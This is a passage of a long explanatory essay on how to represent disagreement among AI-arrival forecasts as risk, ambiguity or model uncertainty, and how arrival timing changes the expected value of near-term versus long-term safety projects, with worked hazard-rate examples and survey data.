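# Disagreement about AI timelines: how to represent it, and what it does to the value of safety work that depends on timing

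## Timelines, timing-dependent safety work and three kinds of uncertainty

Forecasters disagree by decades about when artificial intelligence (AI) will match or exceed people at most intellectual work. They also disagree about how fast the economy would grow afterwards. The disagreement about timing matters for AI safety work, meaning research and preparation intended to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm, because some of that work helps only if the technology arrives soon and some only if it arrives late. A foundation or a doctoral student has to choose between the two kinds of work while forecasters still disagree.

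How a planner should choose between safety projects depends partly on how she represents the disagreement about AI timelines. She can combine the forecasts into a single probability distribution over when AI will arrive. She can keep them separate without assigning them weights. Or she can suspect that they all rest on a mistaken picture of how AI develops. Decision theorists call these positions risk, ambiguity and model uncertainty, though usage varies, and the same projects can rank differently under each.

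### What a timeline is

An AI timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone, though a statement like "My timeline is 2035" sounds like a prediction of a single year. The arrival date, or T, is the actual date, which nobody knows.

Forecasters need to say which milestone they mean, because people use labels such as "artificial general intelligence" for quite different things. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts "transformative AI", meaning AI that could take over the world if its goals conflicted with human ones, and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He chose that threshold because most plans need to produce results before it, and the transition will probably disrupt those that would produce results later.

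People often summarize a distribution by its median and its 80% interval. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. The 80% interval runs from the date by which they think arrival is 10% likely to the date by which they think it is 90% likely, leaving a 20% chance that T falls outside it. Ord illustrates both with the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AI soon and a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. For AI that equals top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's median is 2030 and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050. He considers 2028 the most likely year, but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

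Ord's own distribution is even wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He repeated the median in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, and said he could not rule out arrival within nine months, though he thought that less likely.

Giving a forecast as a single year leaves out most of this uncertainty. Someone who hears "four years" will take it to mean something like three to five. Ord also divides Kokotajlo's forecast by US presidential term: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A government that prepared only for the most likely term would be preparing for an outcome that Kokotajlo thinks probably won't happen.

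The hazard rate is the chance per year that AI reaches the milestone, given that it has not done so yet. Actuaries describe mortality the same way. If the hazard rate is a constant *h*, the probability that AI has still not reached the milestone after *t* years is e^(−*ht*), and the median is ln 2 / *h*, or about 0.69 divided by *h*. A forecaster who assumes a constant hazard rate learns nothing from waiting, so after ten years without AI, her median is still as far away as it was at the start.

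Forecasters do not usually think like that. Kokotajlo's median, about four years off, implies an average hazard of roughly 0.17 a year until 2030. His 90% point implies an average of about 0.08 or less over the two decades after that. He thinks that if AI has not arrived by the early 2030s, something has probably delayed it.

### Work whose value depends on the date

Timing-dependent safety work is research or preparation whose value depends on when people do it relative to the arrival date. Most safety work probably qualifies to some degree. Ord described two of the opposing considerations in a 2014 analysis for the Global Priorities Project, a research group. One reason to wait is that people who work on a distant threat understand it poorly and may spend years on the wrong part of it. But the benefits of training, fundraising and recruitment compound, so these are better started early.

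Google DeepMind's research plan is a good example of work that is valuable if powerful AI comes soon. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) say they are highly uncertain about timelines but find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They therefore concentrate on "anytime" mitigations, such as monitoring a system for signs of misuse and restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. A developer could add these quickly to its existing process for building AI systems.

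The plan assumes that developers will keep scaling up learning and search with more computation and data. Shah and colleagues accept that many of their plans would no longer be appropriate if another approach displaced this one. A technique fitted closely to today's systems might therefore be very useful if AI arrives in 2029, but of little use if it arrives in 2045 and is built with a different approach.

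Founding a research field is the opposite case. In his Forethought essay, Ord recalls that when he first met Allan Dafoe, about ten years earlier, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", the field Dafoe was trying to start. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. If transformative AI had arrived two years after that meeting, Dafoe's effort would presumably have achieved almost nothing.

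Work that takes years to have an effect can still be worth doing. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to go from plan to real influence, and he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book project therefore keeps about 80% of the expected value it would have had if AI were no concern. That discount is mild, but it depends on whose timeline distribution is used. With Kokotajlo's median of about four years, the same book would lose more than half its expected value, ignoring the difference between the milestones the two are forecasting.

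Neither example is a pure case, since monitoring techniques may well still work after a change of design, and a young field can do some good in its third year. Any project a funder considers will be less clear-cut than the two in the numerical example below.

### Two urns and a hurricane

Suppose an urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a player wins $100 if she draws the colour she bet on. She does not know which colour she will draw, but she knows the odds. This kind of uncertainty is called risk, where the decision maker accepts a single probability distribution over the outcomes.

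The word "accepts" matters in that definition because economists often reserve "risk" for cases like the urn, where somebody can count the balls, and no one can do that for AI. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) uses a wider sense, which covers a person's subjective uncertainty about outcomes given a single, fully specified belief. In that sense, a planner who adopts one timeline as her own faces risk, even if only her judgement supports it. It is still risk when the odds come in stages. If a fair coin decides which of two urns she draws from, and she knows what is in both, she can combine the chances into one probability.

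A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but in an unknown ratio. EconPort's *Experimental discussion of the Ellsberg paradox* describes the game, in which subjects choose an urn as well as a colour. Many people prefer the 50–50 urn whichever colour they are betting on, and no single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this. Someone who prefers the 50–50 urn for a bet on red seems to think that the chance of red in the other urn is below one half. If she also prefers it for a bet on black, she seems to think the same of black, but the two chances have to add up to one. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people choose this way deliberately, and that an observer cannot infer meaningful probabilities from their choices.

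The second urn is a case of ambiguity, meaning uncertainty described by several distributions with no agreed weights among them. Aydogan, Berger and colleagues (2022) point out in *Three layers of uncertainty* that an urn of N balls in two colours has N + 1 possible compositions, so an urn of 100 balls has 101. If the player knew which composition was right, she would face an ordinary risk. She has no agreed way to weight the 101 compositions, but she knows that one of them is correct.

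*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) studies how insurers price hurricane cover on the Atlantic coast of the United States. Risk Management Solutions, a leading supplier of forecasts, combines 13 models of how often hurricanes reach land, some of which contradict each other. One group treats hurricane activity as alternating between busy and quiet periods, and so includes a chance that the current busy period will end. Another group attributes the quiet 1970s and 1980s to airborne particles, mainly volcanic, that cooled the sea. These models include no such chance, and they forecast more landfalls. At most one of the two accounts can be right, and both could be wrong.

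The historical record is too short to settle the matter. Insurers have at most 120 years of usable data on hurricane frequency, but the British regulator requires them to hold a portfolio that would bankrupt them no more than once in 200 years. The supplier takes a weighted average of the 13 models. Insurers told Roussos, Bradley and Frigg that they were uneasy about such averages, but they still have to quote a price. In practice they may multiply the averaged probabilities by some factor greater than one, which managers with little knowledge of the modelling choose ad hoc.

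This is model uncertainty, which means not knowing which structural model generates the outcomes, or whether any model on the list is right. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2020) analyses decision makers who have a list of models and fear that none of them is correct.

People seem to treat the three situations differently. Aydogan and colleagues offered 125 students at Bocconi University in Milan real-money bets on the colour of a card. In one version, the deck held either 25% or 75% black cards, with equal probability. In another, it held one of those proportions, with unknown probability. In a third, it probably held one of them but might hold some other proportion. Over these decks and a parallel set with more extreme proportions, the students would give up on average 8.4% of their expected winnings to avoid the unknown probabilities,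 and a further 5.3% to avoid the possibility of an unlisted deck. A follow-up with risk professionals supported the distinction. Because these results describe how people choose, they don't settle whether a funder ought to pay such premiums.

Aydogan and colleagues note that the same three layers appear whenever experts disagree. The first is risk, the uncertainty within each expert's forecast. The second is ambiguity about which expert to rely on. The third is the chance that all of them are mistaken.

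### How the terms overlap

Aydogan and colleagues call that third layer "misspecification" and use "model uncertainty" to cover both doubt about which model is correct and doubt about the whole list. They add that economists often describe both situations as "ambiguous". Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), separate the two more sharply, using ambiguity for doubt about the weights to put on the models and misspecification for doubt about the models themselves. *Distributionally robust portfolio maximisation and marginal utility pricing* (2021), however, concedes that the distinction "may appear artificial" and uses "model uncertainty" for misspecification in its broadest sense. Even the hurricane case doesn't fit neatly into one category, since Roussos, Bradley and Frigg approach it with a theory of choice under ambiguity.

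From here on, "ambiguity" means that the planner has several distributions and no agreed weights for them, but thinks her list is adequate. "Model uncertainty" means that she is asking which mechanism drives the outcome and is not willing to assume that her list is adequate. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* treats this as a difference in a person's attitude towards her own models, which seems right. The same pair of AI forecasts can therefore present ambiguity to one planner and model uncertainty to another. A third planner who is willing to put 50% on each forecast is in the same position as someone drawing from the urn with known contents.

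### The two-forecaster example

A small numerical example makes the differences easier to follow. The numbers are illustrative arithmetic, chosen for convenience, and are nobody's estimate of anything.

There are two forecasters. The fast forecaster believes in a constant hazard rate of 0.20 a year, which gives a median of 3.5 years. The slow forecaster believes in a constant hazard rate of 0.03 a year, which gives a median of 23 years. (People with medians about that far apart do exist, though they rarely have quite the same milestone in mind.)

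There are also two projects. The near-term project is worth 2 if AI arrives between years 1 and 8, and nothing otherwise. It could be a set of safeguards for current AI systems that takes a year to build and is obsolete after eight. The long-term project is worth 3 if AI arrives after year 8, and nothing otherwise. It might be a new research field that needs eight years to mature. Its higher value reflects the view, which Shah and colleagues also express, that foundational research may take many years to produce results but could bring greater safety benefits.

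The planner has one unit of money, which she can split between the projects however she likes. Returns are constant, so half the money buys half the value.

On the fast forecast, the probability that AI has not arrived by year 1 is e^(−0.2), or 0.819, and the probability that it has not arrived by year 8 is e^(−1.6), or 0.202. The chance that it arrives between those years is the difference, 0.617. The near-term project pays 2 if AI arrives in that window, so its expected value is 1.23. The long-term project pays 3 with probability 0.202, so its expected value is 0.61. The slow forecaster's figures are calculated the same way.

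| | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard rate (per year) | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Median arrival | 3.5 years | 23 years |
| 80% interval | 0.5 to 11.5 years | 3.5 to 77 years |
| Chance of arrival before year 1 | 18% | 3% |
| Chance of arrival between years 1 and 8 | 62% | 18% |
| Chance of arrival after year 8 | 20% | 79% |
| Expected value of near-term project | **1.23** | **0.37** |
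| Expected value of long-term project | **0.61** | **2.36** |

The two forecasts overlap more than their medians suggest. Both forecasters consider any date between about 3.5 and 11.5 years from now credible, and the fast forecaster gives the long-term project a one-in-five chance of proving useful. But the forecasts still favor different projects. The near-term project is about twice as good as the long-term one on the fast forecast, but less than a sixth as good on the slow forecast.

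Constant returns also make the advice extreme. Each forecaster expects any money moved towards her preferred project to raise the expected value, so neither would split the unit. An even split would be worth 0.92 on the fast forecast and 1.36 on the slow one, and each forecaster would consider it wasteful. This leaves open what someone who doesn't fully trust either forecaster should fund.

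## What forecasters disagree about

Real forecasters are at least as far apart as the fast and slow forecasters in the numerical example, whose medians are 3.5 and 23 years. In November 2026, one well-known group gave AI a roughly even chance of surpassing top human experts at virtually everything before 2028. That spring, the typical member of a large expert panel had said that general AI would arrive around 2050 if it arrived this century. The two groups were answering different questions, which explains part of the gap.

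### The current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts several milestones, including the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a company developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead brought their medians for the automated coder forward by more than a year (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). By August, their forecasts had shortened only slightly further (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

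The November revision was much larger. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also forecast "top-expert-dominating AI", a milestone close to the one for which Ord quoted Kokotajlo's median of 2030. That median has almost certainly moved earlier since.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a broader group. The institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has two long-running questions with more than 1,700 forecasters each.

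| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated coder: a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028, Lifland's mid-2030 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human ones without AI | Likely in 2027 |
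| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "Weakly general" AI: one system passes a modest Turing test, a school mathematics exam and similar tests | September 2027 (range September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | "General" AI: one system passes harder tests, including a two-hour adversarial Turing test | November 2030 (range March 2028 to October 2036) |
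| Ord, August 2026 | Transformative AI: could take over the world, and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AGI: beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050, with 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 |

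The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The median expert gives that an 80% chance, so the unconditional chance of arrival by 2050 is about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Interpolating between the quartiles puts the unconditional median in the late 2050s. Both estimates are approximate because they combine the panel's median answers to separate questions. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, and their conditional median was 2047.

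The panelists were forecasting when most of them would agree that AGI exists, so they were also forecasting each other's opinions. The institute revised the report that accompanied *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, after critics found an error connected with this kind of framing.

### Different milestones

The same forecasters can give dates decades apart for different milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Their median for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines, was 2116. Different wordings of the same milestone shifted the answers by 10 to 15 years.

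Tests that sound alike can also measure different things. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) and Metaculus's definition of "general" AI both require a system to pass an adversarial Turing test, in which the judges try hard to expose the machine. Samotsvety's test is against a top-5% human who can consult experts. Metaculus's test allows images and audio as well as text, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Metaculus also has other requirements, including robotics. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that Metaculus's definition is both too strict and too lax, because a system that could do most office work might fail the robotics requirement, while one that passed every test might still be unable to carry out a long project.

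Some predictions are too vague to compare. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to work out what would count as powerful AI before arguing that the prediction was unlikely to come true.

Shared definitions would remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues say that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

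### Different readings of the same data

Much of the argument about near-term dates concerns a single graph, which plots the "time horizons" of AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but the estimated rate depends on where the trend line starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives three doubling times.

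A tenfold rise takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32, doublings.

| Models included | Doubling time | Time for a tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 296 days (about 10 months) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 435 days (about 14 months) |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 651 days (about 21 months) |

If the horizon is now 16 hours, forecasts of when it will reach 160 hours (about four working weeks) differ by almost a year depending on which trend line a forecaster extends. Each further factor of ten adds another year to the difference. Forecasters can't readily use the data to choose between the lines, because METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

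The longest series includes the most models and is least affected by chance, while the recent one best describes current methods. METR's original report noted a possible speed-up, but based on only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update. Newer models then continued the fast trend, which is decent evidence for the shorter doubling time but doesn't show much about how long the trend will last.

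People have also drawn opposite conclusions from the graph as a whole. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (Second Thoughts, 2025) complained that readers took METR's first results as confirmation that AGI would come within five years. In its view, the results provided little evidence about AGI, except against the most aggressive forecasts.

The expert panel's answers are hard to reconcile with any of the three lines. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at an 80% success rate. The median expert expected that figure to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. That rise takes 2.4 doublings. If the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% one, it would take about 16 months even at METR's slowest rate, until late summer 2027. So the median expert either expected a marked slowdown or was not extrapolating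 from the graph. Before the survey closed, METR added a model with an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, only slightly below the panel's medians of 3.4 and 3.5 hours for the end of the year.

### Different starting assumptions

Forecasters who agree about the trend in METR's graph can still disagree about how long a task an AI must manage before a company would give up its software engineers. The graph does not show this threshold, and Lifland and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether any finite task length corresponds to an automated coder.

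In April, Kokotajlo changed two of his assumptions. He lowered the 80% horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him, and he cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. If the horizon starts at 1.5 hours and grows at a constant doubling time, and a year is 2,000 working hours, the old assumptions require 12 doublings, which take about 5.5 years. The new ones require 10.4 doublings, which take about 3.5 years.

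Kokotajlo's group now prefers to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. This also requires judging how much uplift an automated coder would provide and how fast uplift is growing. An AI Futures Project discussion puts the uplift of an automated coder at 20-fold. Staff reports imply that uplift minus one has been doubling every 3.6 months, but Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because he defers to colleagues who think the doubling time is longer. If uplift were twofold today, it would reach 20-fold in about 15 months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one.

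This kind of deference is reasonable, but it means the forecasts are not independent. Someone who combines Kokotajlo's forecast with those of his colleagues counts part of their opinion twice.

### Different models of progress

Extending a trend line means assuming that whatever drove past progress will continue to do so at a similar rate. Forecasters who expect AI to take over AI research reject this assumption, because better AI would speed up the research that produces still better AI. Each doubling would take less time than the one before. If the first doubling took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, Kokotajlo's 10.4 doublings would take about 27 months instead of 42. The 10% is only an illustration. Lifland and colleagues say that people disagree strongly about how much the horizon trend will accelerate in this way, and that this disagreement can lead to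 "vastly different predictions".

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model behind *AI 2027*. A significant part of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated.

Other forecasters expect bottlenecks, because writing code is only part of AI research and faster coding soon stops helping if the rest cannot be sped up. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examined Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If other work had taken half of researchers' time and were a strict bottleneck, useful code output could at most double, however fast the coding became. So either the bottleneck is looser than that, or much of the extra code is of little use. Estimates of how much research output rose with the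 eightfold increase in code depend on how easily the estimator thinks coding can substitute for other work, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

In November, METR published the most direct evidence so far, after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that benchmark scores had been rising since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no sign of significant bottlenecks over the next 12 months. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR also said that its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. In a response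 reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

Lifland and colleagues then estimated the arrival of the superhuman AI researcher in six ways. A linear extrapolation of AI's skill at choosing good experiments gave the summer of 2027, or slightly later when they allowed for uncertainty in the parameters. An exponential extrapolation of staff reports about uplift gave mid-2028. Their full model, which includes feedback, gave February 2027 when they kept only the simulated histories that matched METR's findings. These results span about 16 months, although the same people produced all of them using much the same evidence and milestone.

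### What a planner can pool

A planner should restate forecasts of different milestones for the same milestone before pooling them. If one milestone is forecast for 2047 and another for 2116, the average of the two dates is not a forecast of either.

When forecasters agree on a forecasting model but disagree about a number in it, such as the doubling time, a single pooled distribution works well. A planner can put some weight on 89 days, some on 196 and the rest in between, then adjust the weights as METR measures new AI systems. Kokotajlo and Lifland already treat their inputs this way.

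Pooling forecasts is harder to defend when the forecasters disagree about the mechanism. If feedback from automated research dominates, progress accelerates sharply, and if a strict bottleneck dominates, it may stall. Averaging the two gives a moderate course that neither side expects. There is also no obvious reason the truth must be one of the two. The AI Futures Project's model failed in roughly this way. In August, even the most aggressive forecast on the team gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as METR's findings implied. The team adjusted parameters and also asked whether the model itself was wrong, but reached no firm conclusion.

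The line between the two cases isn't sharp. A planner choosing between 89 and 196 days may be deciding whether AI development entered a new phase in 2024, which is a question about mechanism. In May 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd faced the same problem in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, after Anthropic had released two strong models in quick succession. They might have been the start of an acceleration, or the second might have been a one-off result of an unusually large and unsustainable increase in computing power.

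### How much of the spread lies between forecasters

Disagreement between forecasters is only part of the uncertainty, since each of them is also unsure. The law of total variance separates the two. Let F stand for which forecaster is right. Then

Var(T) = E[Var(T | F)] + Var(E[T | F]).

The first term is the average of the forecasters' own variances, and the second is the variance of their means.

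With a constant hazard rate *h*, the mean arrival date is 1/*h* years away and the variance is 1/*h*². The fast forecaster in the two-forecaster example has a mean of 5 years and a variance of 25, and the slow one has a mean of 33.3 years and a variance of 1,111. If the planner gives them equal weight, the average variance is 568. Each mean lies 14.2 years from the midpoint, so the variance of the means is 14.2², or about 201. The total variance is 769, and disagreement between the forecasters accounts for 26% of it.

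So even if someone proved one of the two right, most of the uncertainty would on average remain. But the 26% figure depends on weighting the forecasters equally, and a planner facing ambiguity does not have those weights. The share is 35% with 90% of the weight on the fast forecaster and 7% with 90% on the slow one. It also depends on what the planner wants to know. The slow forecaster's long tail dominates the variance in arrival year, but the value of the long-term project depends only on whether AI arrives after year 8. For that yes-or-no question, disagreement accounts for 34% of the variance.

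The same calculation is possible, very roughly, for Ord and Kokotajlo. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, so it makes more sense to measure spread proportionally, using the logarithm of the number of years until arrival. The calculation assumes that both distributions are roughly bell-shaped on that scale. For Kokotajlo, it uses the forecast that Ord quoted, which has a median about 4 years away and an 80% interval from 1 year to at least 24. Ord's median is about 12 years away. With equal weights, the difference between the medians accounts for at most about 15% of the total variance, and the rest comes from each man's uncertainty about his own date.

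Under the November forecasts, the share rises to about 45% if Kokotajlo's median is now around the start of 2028 and his distribution is proportionally as wide as before. This crude estimate ignores the difference in milestones and the November assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Kokotajlo may well have narrowed his distribution too, given how far he moved his median. Still, the estimate suggests that a planner should not treat the share as fixed.

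Published aggregates are less useful for this purpose. The Forecasting Research Institute's quartiles show how unsure a typical panelist is, but don't measure how much panelists disagree with each other. Aggregates can also shift because different people are answering, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out, which is a good reason to follow individuals. Lifland's median for top-expert-dominating AI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to about 2035 in January 2026. By November 2026, he and his colleagues each gave such AI at least a 35% chance of arriving before 2028.

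### Whether sharing information helps

Forecasters' disagreements may not come mainly from knowing different things, so talking may not resolve them. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about AI's existential risk seldom differed over current facts. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agreed about the present state of the technology but disagreed about how fast capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and the study covered risk in general rather than timelines, but the pattern fits the disagreements over feedback and bottlenecks.

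Direct attempts at persuasion have had little success. The Forecasting Research Institute brought AI-risk sceptics and concerned experts together to find the sources of their disagreement. Koçak and colleagues write that this kind of intensive collaboration takes months of structured discussion in small groups and still produces little convergence. Kokotajlo and Lifland, close colleagues who share a model, also kept publishing different forecasts. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update asked why, and whether they were mostly failing to persuade each other.

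New evidence seems to narrow disagreement more than discussion does. In April, the two men's medians for the automated coder were about two years apart. After METR's report, they and their co-authors all expected the superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The expert panel showed a milder convergence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters, twice over nine months, how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Both groups raised their estimates, the superforecasters by more, and the gap between them fell from 0.36 levels to 0.17.

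A forecaster's record might also help a planner decide whom to believe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. These results are a reason to give superforecasters' near-term dates less weight than their reputation suggests, but they are much weaker evidence about 2040, because a trend that holds for 18 months can still run into a bottleneck later.

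Forecasters also updated by different amounts after METR's report. Mowshowitz updated only slightly because he already expected rapid acceleration, and he was surprised that others were surprised. The expert panel made its forecast of 2050 in April and May, six months before the report came out, so it could not take the report into account.

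## How the value of safety work depends on the arrival date

To choose between safety projects, a planner needs a forecast of when AI will arrive and an estimate of how much good each project would do if AI arrived in, say, two years or twenty. A project's leverage is the amount of good it is expected to do if AI arrives on a particular date.

### Probability times leverage

A project's expected value is the sum, over every possible arrival date, of the probability of that date multiplied by the project's leverage at that date:

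V = Σ P(T = t) × L(t).

The two-forecaster example has this form. The near-term project has a leverage of 2 in years 1 to 8 and zero otherwise. The forecasters agree about the leverage of both projects and disagree only about the probabilities.

Delaney suggests in *What timelines to act on* that people who already work at leading AI developers should concentrate on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast. An employee can influence a decision next month, while a student probably won't be able to influence anything for years.

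### Lag, obsolescence and sequence

In the example, leverage jumps from zero to full strength and back, but for most real work it changes more gradually. A project does nothing during its lag, the time between its start and its first useful effect. Afterwards it may slowly lose relevance as AI methods change. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) makes this point about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Much of this research involves experiments on particular AI models, and a researcher who picks the wrong kind of model may learn little about the systems that eventually matter.

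Both effects are easy to calculate if the hazard rate is a constant *h*. Suppose the lag is ℓ years and the work then loses relevance at a rate of δ a year. If it would be worth A at the end of the lag, its expected value today is

V = A × e^(−*h*ℓ) × *h* / (*h* + δ).

The factor e^(−*h*ℓ) is the chance that AI has not arrived by the end of the lag. The factor *h*/(*h* + δ) is the average share of the work's value that remains when AI arrives. The figures below are again illustrative, calculated with a lag of five years and a decay rate of 0.10 a year, which halves the value about every seven years.

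| Share of value that remains | Fast forecaster | Slow forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| After the lag alone | 37% | 86% |
| After obsolescence alone | 67% | 23% |
| After both | 25% | 20% |

Safety work that takes a long time to produce results loses the most value if AI comes soon, while work closely tied to today's methods loses the most to obsolescence if AI comes late. Work with both weaknesses is a poor choice under either forecast.

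Adding people shortens some lags. If a six-year research programme consists of independent tasks, twice as many researchers might finish it in three years, which would raise the fast forecaster's estimate of the chance that it finishes in time from 30% to 55%. But if it consists of four 18-month stages, each needing the results of the one before, extra researchers make no difference. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compares this to building a skyscraper one storey at a time. The need to work in sequence is a reason to start deep research early, though Ord is less sure about it than about any other factor he considers. The business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most.

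Treating unfinished work as worthless may also be too harsh. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that people could prompt future AI to continue an incomplete research agenda, so even agendas that would take humans decades to make practical are worth starting. In the two-forecaster example, this would give the long-term project some leverage in years 1 to 8. If the half-built field were worth about 1 in those years, a third of its finished value, the fast forecaster would be indifferent between the two projects.

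Handing unfinished safety projects to AI depends on people having capable AI under control for long enough to use it. In Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), William MacAskill and Mia Taylor expect little time for this if AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027. They expect more if it happens in 2045, when progress would probably be slower. So the handover is least likely to work if timelines are short, which is when unfinished projects most need it.

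### Build capacity, or work on the problem now

Ord's 2014 essay is mainly about the order of work on a larger scale. His reason for putting off research on a distant threat is "nearsightedness", the risk that the researcher will misjudge what needs doing or do what others would have done anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later.

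Besides training and recruitment, Ord wanted people to do "course setting" early, because a movement heading in the wrong direction benefits more from an earlier correction. He suggested that an early hour of recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work, and that labour used for growth or for setting a better direction might produce ten times as much value. He recommended more of this work over the following decade and more research on specific risks after that. He allowed exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or that gives a new field academic standing.

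How much growth matters depends heavily on the arrival date. Forethought puts the past growth of the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, at 10–25% a year. From January 2026, that growth would multiply the community's resources by 1.2 to 1.6 by the end of 2027, by 2.6 to 9.3 by the end of 2035, and by 6.7 to 87 by the end of 2045. Such rates can't continue forever. If they did, the slow forecaster would calculate an infinite expected size for the community when AI arrives, because the community would grow by at least 10% a year while the chance that AI had still not arrived fell by only 3% a year. Ord expected growth to level off once the most easily interested people had joined.

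His advice also assumed there was plenty of time. The survey he used had a median of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, or 2050 among leading researchers, which left 25 to 35 years. The decade he set aside for building capacity ended in 2024, and his own median estimate is now about 12 years away. By his reasoning, the balance should have shifted considerably towards targeted work.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that there was a case for targeted work even then, because only people working now can prepare for an early arrival, while many others will have the chance to prepare for a late one. He compared an extra unit of work on the problem of AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with one on the problem of AI arriving in 20 to 70 years (L, for later).

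His model assumes that nobody knows how hard the problem is, to within several orders of magnitude. The chance of solving it then rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources people devote to it. Going from 10 researchers to 20 helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one more researcher is worth a tenth as much in a field ten times the size. The ratio of the two values is

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S).

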